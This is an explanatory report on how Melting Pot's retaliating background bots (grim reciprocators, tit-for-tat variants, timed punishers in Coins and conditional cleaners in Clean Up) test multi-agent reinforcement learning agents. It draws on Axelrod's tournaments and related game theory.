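# Retaliating bots in Melting Pot: testing how AI agents respond when they provoke a partner

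## Held-out tests in Melting Pot and the idea of a retaliating partner

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-agent games for testing how trained AI agents behave towards partners they have not encountered before. A group at DeepMind released it in 2021 and expanded it in 2022. In most of the games, the players' interests partly coincide and partly clash, so an agent can do well by cooperating with a partner and can sometimes do better, for a while, by exploiting one. Some partners retaliate against agents that exploit them.

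*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-player game that shows the pattern in its simplest form. The players move around a map and pick up green and red resources. When one fires a beam at the other, both receive rewards that depend on what each has collected, with green resources counting toward cooperation and red ones toward defection. Both players then leave the map for five time steps and return to start collecting from scratch. Trained agents usually have more than fifty such encounters in an episode.

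In one test on this map, the agent's partner is a bot that has cooperated in every encounter so far. The agent then defects by bringing red resources to an encounter, and earns more from that encounter than it would have by cooperating. From then on, the bot collects red until the episode ends, whatever the agent does. The agent's defection is a provocation, meaning an act that counts towards the bot's rule for retaliating, and the bot's response is the sanction.

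Before the sanction, an agent might avoid provoking the bot and keep cooperating, even though defecting would earn more reward in the short run. After a sanction, it might escalate, harming the bot more than the agent's own reward would justify, or it might carry on as if nothing had happened. Counting defections is not enough to identify the agent's response, because once this bot has switched permanently, defecting also earns the agent more reward than cooperating.

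The agent cannot directly see what kind of partner it faces. In another test on the same map, the bot cooperates unconditionally, and the agent earns the highest reward by defecting every time. The two bots follow the same strategy until the agent first defects. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that an agent should in practice cooperate, since it cannot know beforehand how a partner will react and a single defection may ruin the rest of the episode. That advice is sensible when many partners are unforgiving, but if most cooperate unconditionally, defecting once early on to test the partner could well be worth the risk.

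### Substrates, scenarios and scores

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) sum up the design in an equation: substrate plus background population equals scenario. The substrate is the game world without its players, which consists of the map, objects, rules and rewards. Formally, it is a partially observable general-sum Markov game. This means that the state changes step by step according to what all the players do, each player sees only part of it, and each collects its own reward, though one player's gain need not be another's loss. An agent typically sees an 11-by-11-square window as raw pixels, with most of the window in front of it. The agent isn't given the rules and has to learn them by playing.

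The partners, called background bots, come from a background population. They are trained networks whose behaviour the designers fix before the test. A scenario places some of these bots in a substrate with the agents under test, called focal agents. Evaluators draw the focal agents from a population produced by one training method, so a Melting Pot result measures the method directly and any single agent only indirectly.

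Scenarios also differ in who is in the majority, which is the bots in visitor mode and the focal agents in resident mode. Leibo and colleagues explain why both are useful with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. It cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' vehicles or will soon make up most of the traffic, so the cars have to cope in either case. In the eight-player version of the green-and-red game, one visitor-mode scenario places a single focal agent among seven retaliating bots, while a resident-mode scenario puts six focal agents with two bots that always defect. The two-player game has one agent and one bot, so it fits neither mode.

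The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the total reward each focal agent can expect over an episode, averaged over the focal agents alone. In the two-player game, this is the agent's own reward. Leibo and colleagues chose it because they wanted a rigorous, easily interpreted measure for comparing algorithms. Agapiou and colleagues add that many other measures would not work across the whole suite. For instance, the sum of all players' rewards is always zero in purely competitive games.

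The score has two limitations for studying retaliation. It leaves out the bots' losses, so an agent that prospers at its partner's expense can score as well as one that prospers together with its partner. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose the background per-capita return, the average reward of the bots, as a secondary measure, because harm to the bots may hint at the harm an agent would do to people. The second limitation is that both measures are totals for an episode, so they don't show whether the agent changed its behavior after the sanction.

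The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, a few of them with retaliating partners. The second has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and it added the two-player version of the green-and-red game. The project's page, Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, reports more than 256 scenarios. *Molten Pot* (2026) builds on five of the substrates and 47 scenarios to create a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from recorded play.

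### The zero-shot rule

Most agents tested in Melting Pot learn by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network plays the game many times and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to increase its reward. Developers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. Agapiou and colleagues trained each of their agents for a billion steps. However, developers may not train agents in the test scenarios, so no agent meets the background bots before the evaluation.

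The agent also does not learn during the evaluation, in the sense of changing its weights, which is what "zero-shot" means here. Its weights stay the same even after it is sanctioned for the first time.

An agent's behaviour can still change during an episode. Leibo and colleagues define a policy as a rule that picks an agent's actions based on everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. Their baseline agents carry this history in an LSTM, a type of network that passes an internal state from one step to the next. Two agents with identical weights can therefore act differently at the same spot on the map if only one of them has just met with a defection. An agent can adjust to a retaliating partner only through this memory, within the episode.

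Memory helps an agent only if it learned a suitable response in training. Leibo and colleagues point out that a population will do well only if its members, in play with each other, explored behaviour similar to that of the bots. If none of an agent's training partners ever retaliated, it was never rewarded for stopping after a sanction, or for holding back in the first place. The agent also has to notice the sanction. It can see its own inventory but not its partner's, so it must infer the partner's choice from the resources it sees the partner collect or from how the encounters turn out. An agent that keeps defecting after punishment may have missed the change, may have no learned response to it, or may be doing what earns the most reward in the circumstances. The zero-shot rule is therefore a good reason to be slow to call the agent stubborn or spiteful, even if a person who behaved the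 same way might seem so.

### Social dilemmas and repeated play

The green-and-red game is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by pursuing its own interest but all of them lose if everyone does so. In *Melting Pot*, DeepMind's announcement of the first release, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) use road traffic as an example. Each self-driving car has an incentive to get its passenger to the destination as fast as possible, but when all the cars act on it, the congestion slows everyone down.

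The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the green-and-red game is a variation on it. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In the version political scientist Robert Axelrod uses in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators. The definition also requires that players earn more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other, which here would average 2.5 points per player per round.

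If the players meet only once, self-interest leads both to defect. They also defect in every round when the number of rounds is fixed and known, at least if they reason all the way through. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Without a known last round, this reasoning has no starting point, and the prospect of retaliation can keep both players cooperating.

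Melting Pot's first release had this problem. Its episodes lasted exactly 1,000 steps, and Leibo and colleagues wrote that the best strategy against retaliating bots was probably to cooperate until near the end, then defect when it was too late to be punished. In the second release, the repeated matrix games, which include the green-and-red game, run for at least 1,000 steps and then have a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each further 100. Axelrod had made a similar change decades earlier. His first Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, played between programs submitted by game theorists, used games of exactly 200 moves. When he repeated the tournament, he let chance decide the length.

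### Grim trigger and tit-for-tat

Grim trigger is the harshest of the well-known retaliatory strategies. A player using it cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. It is usually attributed to James Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), and Axelrod called the program that played it in his tournament FRIEDMAN.

Slantchev's lecture notes *Game Theory* (2004) work out when the threat deters defection. The payoffs are 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being the victim. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. Cooperating throughout is worth 2 per round. Defecting at once brings 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, a weighted average of 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ. This exceeds 2 only if δ is below one half. A player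 whose δ is at least one half therefore gains nothing by provoking its partner, provided it knows the partner is playing grim trigger.

Slantchev also distinguishes a "naive" form of the strategy, which reacts only to the other player's defections, from one in which a player's own defections also set off the punishment. Melting Pot's version is close to the naive form. Agapiou and colleagues call these bots grim reciprocators and vary k, the number of defections needed to set them off. A bot with k = 1 is "hair-trigger", while others wait for a second or third defection. The eight-player game in the first release departs further from the textbook strategy because a bot that had switched defected against everyone it met, including players who had not harmed it.

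Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It therefore meets each defection with one defection and resumes cooperating once the other player does. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted it to both of Axelrod's tournaments, and it won both, against 13 other entries in the first and 61 in the second. Limited retaliation falls between tit-for-tat and grim trigger. A player using it punishes for a set number of rounds and then cooperates again, regardless of what the other player did during those rounds.

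Two of Axelrod's terms describe what these strategies have in common. A strategy is "nice" if it is never the first to defect, and "provocable" if even a single defection by the other player can bring a defection in return. Axelrod found that the eight best entries in the first tournament were all nice, and that none of the others were. He was more surprised by the value of provocability. In a short adaptation of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, he recalls that he began the project thinking one should be slow to anger, but the tournaments taught him to respond quickly, because an unanswered defection suggests to the other side that defecting works. A grim reciprocator that waits for a second defection is nice but not fully provocable, because it lets the first go unpunished. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could benefit from this if it knew which bot it was facing.

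Retaliation can also lower the score of the side that uses it. FRIEDMAN, the least forgiving of the nice programs, scored lowest among them. Even tit-for-tat got stuck in mutual defection in one game against JOSS, a near-copy of it that occasionally defected without provocation. Each program answered the other's last defection with one of its own, and after JOSS's second unprovoked defection, on move 25, neither cooperated again. They finished with 236 and 241 points, while steady cooperation would have earned them about 600 each. Agapiou and colleagues warn that agents that meet Melting Pot's tit-for-tat bot can fall into similar cycles, and they recommend forgiveness as a way out.

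Another entry, TESTER, faced nearly the same choice as a focal agent. It defected on the first move to see how the other player would respond. If the other player retaliated, TESTER returned to cooperation and played tit-for-tat for the rest of the game; if not, it went on to defect every other move. TESTER lost very little by doing this against tit-for-tat, because both players were cooperating by the third move. A hair-trigger grim reciprocator would have defected from the second move to the last, even though TESTER returned to cooperation.

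## How the matrix-game bots detect a defection and retaliate

The green-and-red game belongs to a family of Melting Pot substrates called "in the matrix". Each encounter between two players works like one round of a game whose payoffs fit in a small table, or matrix. Three games in the family have retaliating bots: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Each comes in a two-player version called Repeated and an eight-player version called Arena.

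In Chicken, players choose between "dove" and "hawk", and both do worst if both play hawk. In Stag Hunt, they do best if both play "stag", but a player who doubts the other can play "hare", which gives the same reward whatever the other does. Green resources count toward cooperating (dove or stag) and red ones toward defecting (hawk or hare). The bots follow much the same rules in all three games, so "defect" below also covers playing hawk or hare.

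### An encounter step by step

Every player starts with one green and one red resource in its inventory and picks up more on the map. According to *The Matrix*, the documentation for a port of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma to another software framework, the beam starts an encounter only if both players have picked up at least one resource since the last encounter.

The game then turns each inventory into a mixed strategy, which gives a probability for each possible move. As Agapiou and colleagues define it, the probability of a move is simply the share of the inventory that its resource makes up:

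probability of defecting = red ÷ (red + green)

A player that has picked up five red resources and no green ones holds six red and one green, so its probability of defecting is 6/7, or about 86%. After a single red pick-up it is 2/3. The two starting resources, one red and one green, always count, so no player ever cooperates or defects completely. The game gives each player the average reward that the two strategies would earn against each other, rather than drawing a move at random from these probabilities.

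After the encounter, the game takes both players off the map for 5 steps in the Repeated games and 50 in the Arena games. They return with one resource of each colour. The second release introduced a random ending, which makes an episode last about 2,000 steps on average. The port also stops any episode that reaches 5,000 steps.

The longer removal time greatly limits how much an agent can learn about its partners. In a Repeated game, an agent has 50 or more encounters, all with the same bot. In an Arena game, it could have at most 20 encounters in the first 1,000 steps, even if it spent no time collecting, and it has seven possible partners, so it may meet a particular bot only two or three times.

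### What counts as a defection

The bots' rules are worded as if each move were either cooperation or defection, although an inventory can fall anywhere in between. Suppose an agent picks up two green resources and three red ones. Including the starting pair, it holds three green and four red, so its probability of defecting is 57%. This would count as a defection under a rule that required any red majority, but not under one that required a clear surplus of red.

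Agapiou and colleagues describe the triggers only in words, such as "defected on once", and give no numerical cut-off. Anyone counting an agent's provocations should therefore take the cut-off from Leibo and colleagues' public code. Recording the agent's share of red at each encounter would also help, since an agent that stays just below the cut-off behaves differently from one that collects only green.

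The bots' own moves are probably easier to read. In the two-player versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt, the bots that always try to make the same move aim to collect at least five or seven matching resources before they interact. If they pick up nothing else, they have an 86% or 89% chance, respectively, of playing that move.

These rules count only what happens in encounters, so an agent can also harm a bot in ways they don't cover. In the port, three hits from the beam destroy a resource, so an agent could shoot the green resources before the bot reaches them. It could also avoid the bot, which earns nothing without an encounter. Both would lower the background per-capita return, but neither would make a grim reciprocator retaliate.

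### The puppet method

It is hard to write a single reward function that makes a network cooperate until another player defects against it and then defect for the rest of the episode. Melting Pot instead uses "puppets", in which a neural network learns several simple behaviours and a short script selects which one to use.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024), an account of a 2023 competition based on the suite, divides the work of creating a bot into specification, training and quality control. The designers first decide what the bot should do and choose events in the game that can serve as goals. For a retaliating bot in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two goals would be enough: to interact while holding mostly green, and to interact while holding mostly red.

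During training, the network receives its current goal as an input alongside the image of the map. The goal switches at random intervals, and the network earns reward for following whichever one is active. The network contains several policies and learns what proportions to blend them in for each goal; the designers don't assign one policy to each goal.

The script then links events to goals in the form Trivedi and colleagues describe as "if this event, then run that behavior". A script for a grim reciprocator would start with the green goal, count defections against the bot and switch to the red goal when the count reaches the limit. The game's events include information about other players that focal agents lack, so a script can identify a partner's move without using pixels.

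The network therefore doesn't learn when to retaliate. A few lines of code determine that, regardless of how much reward the bot has lost or whether retaliation will earn any of it back. The bots are useful for testing other agents because an evaluator knows in advance which act should bring which response, but they are a poor guide to how a person, or an agent that had learned to retaliate by itself, would react to a borderline case.

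A puppet must handle partners that behave like the agents it will meet in the test, so the designers train it alongside at least some bots that are likely to end up similar to focal agents, such as bots that learn from the game's ordinary rewards. They then test each candidate in 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, some from its own training group and some from outside it, and reject it if it fails to pursue the event it was trained on. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the contest's bots came from the same puppet process.

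### The rules of each bot

Each bot's script is a small state machine, which is a list of states and the events that move the bot between them.

The hair-trigger grim reciprocator has two states, cooperating and defecting, and once it starts defecting it never cooperates again. The two-strikes version has an extra state in between, in which it has suffered one defection but still cooperates. Agapiou and colleagues don't describe any way for a partner to remove a strike by cooperating again, so two defections 30 encounters apart should have the same effect as two in a row.

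Some Arena scenarios mix grim reciprocators with limits of one, two and three defections. They look the same while they are all cooperating. For the mixed scenario in Chicken, Agapiou and colleagues write that an agent can play hawk k times against each bot before it has to settle on dove, where k is the bot's limit. By their definition, however, the k-th hawk triggers retaliation, so the agent can safely play hawk only k − 1 times. This matches their advice to play hawk only once against a two-strikes bot.

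These bots closely resemble the standard grim strategy in Axelrod, a Python library of Prisoner's Dilemma strategies. The library also has a variant called Forgetful Grudger, which forgets a defection after ten rounds. No grim reciprocator in the matrix games does this, so an agent that provokes one cannot restore cooperation with it.

The tit-for-tat bot also has two states, but it can return from defecting to cooperating after a single cooperative encounter with the agent. It appears only in the Repeated games, where the partner is always the same player.

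Noisy tit-for-tat follows the same rule but sometimes defects when it should have cooperated. Agapiou and colleagues say this happens relatively often, without giving a rate, and they describe no errors in the other direction. An agent that copies every move exactly can get stuck in mutual defection with such a bot, as tit-for-tat did with JOSS in Axelrod's tournament. Because the bot's errors only turn cooperation into defection, they can't end the cycle, so the agent has to cooperate first. In a scenario with this bot, some of the defections an agent suffers are sanctions and others are accidents, but they look the same to the agent.

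A corrigible bot starts by defecting and changes to tit-for-tat once the agent has punished it by defecting. A second version changes to noisy tit-for-tat. Defecting can therefore start cooperation with a corrigible bot, although it would end cooperation with a grim reciprocator. This defection is not a provocation as this report uses the term, because the bot has not yet cooperated. Agapiou and colleagues advise an agent to start cooperating after verifying that the bot is "consistently cooperating". An agent that keeps defecting while it waits can't verify this, because tit-for-tat answers each defection with another. It has to cooperate at least once to find out whether the bot has changed.

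Another bot cooperates for a while and then switches to defection whatever the agent has done, so its defection isn't retaliation. It would look just like a grim reciprocator to an agent that defected shortly before the switch. An evaluator can use it to check whether an agent responds specifically to sanctions or to any partner that stops cooperating.

The table gives the scenario numbers that Agapiou and colleagues use. The two-player numbers are the same in all three games.

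| Bot | All three Repeated games | Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | Chicken Arena | Stag Hunt Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair-trigger grim reciprocator | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Two-strikes grim reciprocator | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Mixed grim reciprocators (k from 1 to 3) | – | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Tit-for-tat | 5 | – | – | – |
| Noisy tit-for-tat | 6 | – | – | – |
| Switches to defection after a while, unprovoked | 7 | – | – | – |
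| Corrigible, then tit-for-tat | 8 | – | – | – |
| Corrigible, then noisy tit-for-tat | 9 | – | – | – |

In most of these Arena scenarios, one focal agent visits seven bots. The mixed scenarios in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt have three focal agents and five bots.

Scenario numbers differ between the first and second releases. Scenario 5 of the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma had hair-trigger bots in the first release but has the mixed group in the second, so a result for "scenario 5" is ambiguous without a version number. In Stag Hunt, the first release had only one scenario with grim reciprocators, scenario 2, which placed two focal agents among six bots.

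### How retaliation spreads in the Arena games

In a Repeated game, only the focal agent can provoke the bot, but in an Arena game the bots also meet one another. A hair-trigger bot in the Prisoner's Dilemma starts defecting if any co-player defects against it, and if it then meets another hair-trigger bot, that bot starts defecting too.

Leibo and colleagues describe the outcome in the first release as a "wave of recrimination" that soon has all the bots defecting. In principle, a bot that has started defecting could target only the player who defected against it, because each player keeps a distinct colour for the whole episode.

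To estimate roughly how fast defection spreads, suppose that one agent and seven hair-trigger bots form four random pairs in each round, and that the agent defects once and then always cooperates. The number of bots that have turned can at most double each round, so reaching all seven takes at least three more rounds, and about 4.7 on average. If a round lasts 100 steps, half of them off the map and half spent collecting, that average is under 500 steps, and even the shortest episode lasts 1,000. In the real game, players meet whoever is nearby rather than at random, so a bot that stays in a far corner could take longer to turn.

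With two-strikes bots, the wave starts more slowly because each bot retaliates only after two defections against it, no matter who commits them. An agent that follows the advice for Chicken and plays hawk once against each of the seven bots triggers no retaliation, but it leaves every bot one strike from turning. The group is then as fragile as a hair-trigger population, and one more hawk from anyone, even by accident, can set off retaliation that spreads through all of it.

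Michihiro Kandori analysed punishment that spreads in this way in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). In his model, members of a community meet in random pairs and know only what has happened in their own encounters. A victim can't recognise the culprit later, so anyone who suffers a defection defects against everybody from then on. Kandori showed that, with suitable payoffs and members who care enough about the future, this threat can keep the whole community cooperating, because the defections spread and eventually reach whoever defected first.

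For this to work in Kandori's model, victims must also be willing to pass the punishment on. They may not be, because doing so speeds up the collapse of cooperation from which they still benefit. The Melting Pot bots pass it on because their script requires it. Kandori's players spread the punishment because they cannot target the defector. The bots' designers could have used the players' colours to do that, but did not.

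A well-known weakness of contagious punishment is that one mistake can end cooperation for everyone, so the Arena bots might trigger one another's retaliation without any provocation from the agent. Leibo and colleagues write that the unconditional cooperators in the first release "rarely" collected red resources, so they may sometimes have done so. Agapiou and colleagues note that green often runs out when many players collect it at once. A bot that finds no green and picks up one red resource has a 2/3 probability of defecting in its next encounter.

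Even a low rate of such accidents would matter. If each player has ten encounters in an episode, the seven bots make about 60 moves against one another. If one in 100 of these moves accidentally counted as a defection, a wave would start in about 45% of episodes in a hair-trigger population, even if the agent always cooperated. With one accident in 1,000 moves, a wave would start in about 6% of episodes. At that lower rate, a check of 30 episodes would miss the fault about one time in six, and a check of 10 would miss it more than half the time.

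These rates are only illustrations, but an evaluator can measure the real rate by running each Arena scenario with an agent that always cooperates and counting how often the bots retaliate anyway. Without that baseline, a low score against bots that retaliate easily doesn't prove that the agent provoked them. In the scenarios with three focal agents, one agent's defection can also bring sanctions on the other two, so an evaluator would need a log of who defected against whom in each encounter to tell which agent provoked the sanctions.

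## Timed punishment, spite and withheld help in Coins and Clean Up

The grim reciprocators in the matrix games never forgive a defection, while the tit-for-tat bots forgive after one cooperative encounter. Bots in two other Melting Pot games, Coins and Clean Up, fall between the two. In Coins, they punish for a limited time, and some begin by going out of their way to hurt the agent. In Clean Up, they stop doing a job that benefits everyone.

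### The rules of Coins

Two players walk around a room where coins appear at random places. Each coin has an equal chance of matching either player's colour. A player gets 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin matches the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour and defect by taking coins of either colour. The incentives are much like those of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

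According to meltingpot-pz's *Coins*, the documentation for a port of the game to another software framework, players can only move, turn or stand still. They can't fire a beam at each other, and they have no separate action for picking up a coin, so walking onto a coin must pick it up. An agent could therefore take a mismatched coin (one of its partner's colour) by accident on the way to one of its own.

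An episode lasts at least 300 steps and then has a chance of ending after every further 100. Agapiou and colleagues give this chance as 0.05%, but then the average episode would last about 200,000 steps. They probably mean a probability of 0.05, or 5%, which gives an average of about 2,300 steps. That is long enough for an agent to be punished several times.

### Four reciprocating partners

Four of the seven Coins scenarios have a partner that cooperates until the agent takes too many mismatched coins.

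| Scenario | Bot | What sets it off | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generous reciprocator | Three mismatched coins within 150 steps | Defects for 150 steps |
| 2 | Harsh reciprocator | One mismatched coin | Defects for 100 steps |
| 3 | Generous strong reciprocator | Three mismatched coins within 150 steps | Acts spitefully for 75 steps, then defects for 75 |
| 4 | Harsh strong reciprocator | One mismatched coin | Acts spitefully for 50 steps, then defects for 50, provided the agent has stopped |

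The generous bots eventually stop counting old offences, so an agent could take two mismatched coins in every 150 steps throughout the episode without being punished. A two-strikes grim reciprocator appears to keep counting the first strike until the episode ends.

Economists use the term "strong reciprocity" for people's willingness to punish wrongdoers at a loss to themselves, even when they will get nothing back. In Coins, the bot takes such a loss during its spiteful phase. A defecting bot takes coins regardless of colour, but a spiteful one prioritises the agent's coins. It still earns 1 for each of these, but it passes up coins of its own colour on the way and loses 2 whenever the agent takes one of them.

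The strong bots punish for as long as the plain ones, but they act spitefully for the first half of that time. Comparing an agent's behaviour in scenarios 1 and 3 is therefore a fairly well-controlled test of whether spite changes its response, provided the agent can tell spite from the plain bots' punishment.

The agent may not be able to tell spite from ordinary defection, because coins are scarce. The port's example settings include a regrowth rate of 0.0005, apparently the chance that a coin appears on an empty site in a given step. The map is 17 by 17 squares, so at most about 14 new coins would appear in 100 steps, or three or four of the agent's colour in a spiteful phase of 50 steps, besides any already on the map. If the agent sees the bot take four coins of the agent's colour in a row, this may still be ordinary defection, which would produce the same run about one time in 16.

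The port also sends each player a signal whenever its partner takes one of its coins. A bot's script could use this signal to count provocations, but an agent that sees only pixels could miss a coin that the bot took outside the agent's window.

### One punishment cycle

Suppose an agent meets the generous strong reciprocator of scenario 3 and takes mismatched coins at steps 200, 260 and 340, but none after that. The cycle runs as follows.

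| Step | Event | Bot's state from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The agent takes its first mismatched coin | Cooperating |
| 260 | The agent takes a second | Cooperating |
| 340 | The agent takes a third, 140 steps after the first | Spiteful |
| 415 | The 75 spiteful steps are over | Defecting |
| 490 | The 75 defecting steps are over | Cooperating |

If the agent had taken the third coin at step 360 instead, 160 steps would have passed since it took the first, and the bot would have kept cooperating.

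The punishment ends after a set time, and the agent does not have to make amends. But if the agent takes three mismatched coins within 150 steps, the bot restarts the spiteful phase. Agapiou and colleagues do not say whether the coins that triggered the first punishment still count. If they do, a single mismatched coin at step 380 restarts the punishment, because it is the third since step 260, and the bot does not cooperate again until step 530. If the count resets, the agent can take two more mismatched coins during the punishment without prolonging it.

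It is also unclear from the description of the harsh bot in scenario 2 whether each new mismatched coin starts another 100 steps of defection. If it does, the agent has to stop taking mismatched coins before the punishment can end. If it doesn't, the agent can keep taking them during the first 100 steps without prolonging the punishment. An evaluator would need to check the code before deciding whether an agent that kept taking coins had made its own situation worse.

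The harsh strong reciprocator in scenario 4 switches from spite to defecting after 50 steps, but only if the agent has stopped taking mismatched coins. After another 50 steps it cooperates, but only if the agent is still leaving those coins alone. If the agent keeps taking them, the bot presumably stays spiteful. To restore cooperation, the agent has to hold back for about 100 steps while the bot takes the agent's coins, which is a much stricter requirement than tit-for-tat's.

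This makes scenario 4 the best of the four for studying repair, where the agent starts cooperating again and this leads the bot to do the same. When this bot resumes cooperating, the agent must have changed its behaviour. In scenario 3, the bot could resume cooperating even if the agent kept taking the occasional mismatched coin.

### The rules of Clean Up

In Clean Up, seven players collect apples, worth 1 each, in an orchard near a river. The river constantly gets dirtier. Apples grow more slowly as it does, and stop growing beyond a certain level of pollution. Players have a short-range beam for cleaning the river, but they must leave the orchard to use it. Each player would do better to eat while others clean, but if nobody cleans, the apples run out. A second beam removes any player it hits from the game for 50 steps.

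According to the meltingpot-pz port's page on *Clean Up*, each step after step 50 has a 50% chance of dirtying another clean patch of river. The cleaning beam reaches three squares and has a short recharge time. Agapiou and colleagues report that apples grow fastest when two players clean at once, so a third player would usually be more useful picking apples.

### Conditional cleaners

Five scenarios have bots that clean only while enough other players are cleaning. When too few are, the bots look for apples instead. The two releases give different thresholds.

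| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots | Other cleaners needed, first release | Other cleaners needed, second release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: one reciprocator | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5: two suspicious reciprocators | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 6: one suspicious reciprocator | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7: resident group of suspicious reciprocators | 2 | 5 | – | 3 |
| 8: one "nice" reciprocator | 6 | 1 | – | 2, after its first 200 steps |

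The second release's thresholds are probably one too high. In scenario 7, all five bots wait for three others to clean, but there are only two focal agents, so the bots would never start. With a threshold of two, the focal agents could start them by cleaning together. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* also describes bots that joined in after a single focal agent began cleaning, in a scenario where the other agents cooperated by getting the bots to work and then only eating apples. The higher thresholds may include the bot itself.

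In scenarios 4 to 7, the bots don't clean until others do. Their idleness at the start is not a sanction, because they have not yet cooperated and the agents haven't provoked them. The bot in scenario 8 is "nice" in Axelrod's sense. It cleans for at least 200 steps, whatever the agents do, and continues only if enough of them help. This makes it easier to exploit, but it also lets an evaluator see how the agents behave before they have any reason to fear losing the bot's help.

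Several conditional cleaners can keep one another going. If there are *n* bots and each needs *t* others to be cleaning, the group can carry on without any focal agent when

*n* − 1 ≥ *t*

In scenario 7, each bot sees four others cleaning, which meets either threshold. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that the focal agents can safely stop cleaning once they have started the group cleaning. The bots follow a retaliatory rule, but an agent's free-riding doesn't trigger it because the number of cleaners doesn't fall below the threshold.

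The two bots in scenario 5 cannot do this, because each sees only one other bot. Leibo and colleagues explain that, with a threshold of two, two agents have to start the bots and one of them can then leave. If the agents take turns, at least one must always be cleaning. Even a brief gap in cleaning can stop the bots, and two agents then have to return to the river to restart them.

### Why withheld help is a weaker signal

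When a bot in Coins takes an agent's coin, the agent loses reward at once. When a conditional cleaner in Clean Up stops cleaning, the effect on the agent is indirect, because the river gets dirtier and apples grow more slowly for everyone. At the port's rate, about 25 more patches become dirty in 50 steps without cleaning. By the time an agent finds fewer apples, the cleaner may have left the river some time ago, and an agent in the orchard may not have seen who left.

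The loss also falls on agents that did nothing wrong. In scenario 4, under the second release's threshold, an agent that cleans steadily while the other five eat gets no help from the bot, so to that agent its cleaning appears to have made no difference. The bot responds to how many players are cleaning, regardless of which ones have done their share.

An agent can even lose the bot's help by trying to be efficient. In Leibo and colleagues' example from scenario 6, two focal agents clean and the bot joins them. An agent that has learned that two cleaners are enough might then go back to the orchard. With only one other player still cleaning, the bot leaves too, and the remaining agent cannot keep the river clean alone. The agents do better if all three players keep cleaning, although this would be wasteful in a group without the bot.

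Finally, a player that isn't cleaning may have reasons unrelated to the agent. In scenario 1, three bots never clean. In scenarios 2 and 3, four bots alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 steps of eating, and an agent might mistake their scheduled departure from the river for punishment. Leibo and colleagues warn that agents with a grim-trigger policy would treat the bots that eat first as defectors and retaliate, when it would be better to clean while the bots eat and eat while they clean.

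Withholding help does benefit the bot, which can look for apples instead of making a sacrifice as the strong reciprocators do. It is a reasonable way for a cooperator to protect itself, but a poor way to tell a particular agent that it has done something wrong. If an agent keeps eating after a conditional cleaner stops, an evaluator should therefore be cautious about describing it as indifferent to punishment. To show that the agent caused the withdrawal, the evaluator would need a record of who was cleaning just before the cleaner stopped.

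### Bots that attack without provocation

An attack is easier to notice than a lack of help, but it isn't necessarily a response to anything the agent did, since some Melting Pot bots attack agents that have left them alone.

Territory is a group of games in which players claim walls by painting them in their own colour. The paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then gives its owner rewards at random intervals. Players also have a beam, and two hits from it permanently destroy a wall or remove a player for the rest of the episode. In Territory: Rooms, players start in separate rooms, which suggests a peaceful way to divide the map, but the aggressors invade their neighbours' rooms and claim the walls there.

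These bots trained only on the game's ordinary rewards, but alongside other bots that got extra reward for zapping. Agapiou and colleagues chose this method to produce bots that would fight hard while still trying to claim territory. It probably works because a player with aggressive neighbours does better if it learns to fight, and the habit persists when the neighbours change.

The two zappers in scenario 0 of Commons Harvest: Open became aggressive in the same way. In this game, players eat apples that grow back only if other apples are nearby, so a greedy player can destroy a whole patch. The zappers overharvest and are quick to fire at anyone near them. In scenario 1, two "pacifists" overharvest but never zap, because their training penalised them for it. Comparing the two scenarios helps an evaluator separate an agent's response to being shot at from its response to losing apples.

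An agent that zaps back at any of these bots may be defending itself. Agapiou and colleagues recommend zapping the overharvesting bots in Commons Harvest when they come too close to a patch, whether or not they have attacked anyone. Zapping a cooperating partner would look like aggression. Like the matrix-game bot that defects unprovoked, these attackers are a useful comparison for the reciprocating bots, because an agent that reacts the same way to both may not have connected the reciprocating bots' harm to its own earlier behaviour.

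Some bots in Territory: Inside Out, where players start around the edge of a maze of walls, come closer to real retaliation. In scenario 5, one focal agent meets four bots that claim moderate amounts of territory and mostly tolerate their neighbours. Agapiou and colleagues write that these bots "will sometimes defend themselves if attacked" but describe no script for this behaviour. The bots therefore seem to have learned it during training, unlike the reciprocators in Coins and Clean Up.

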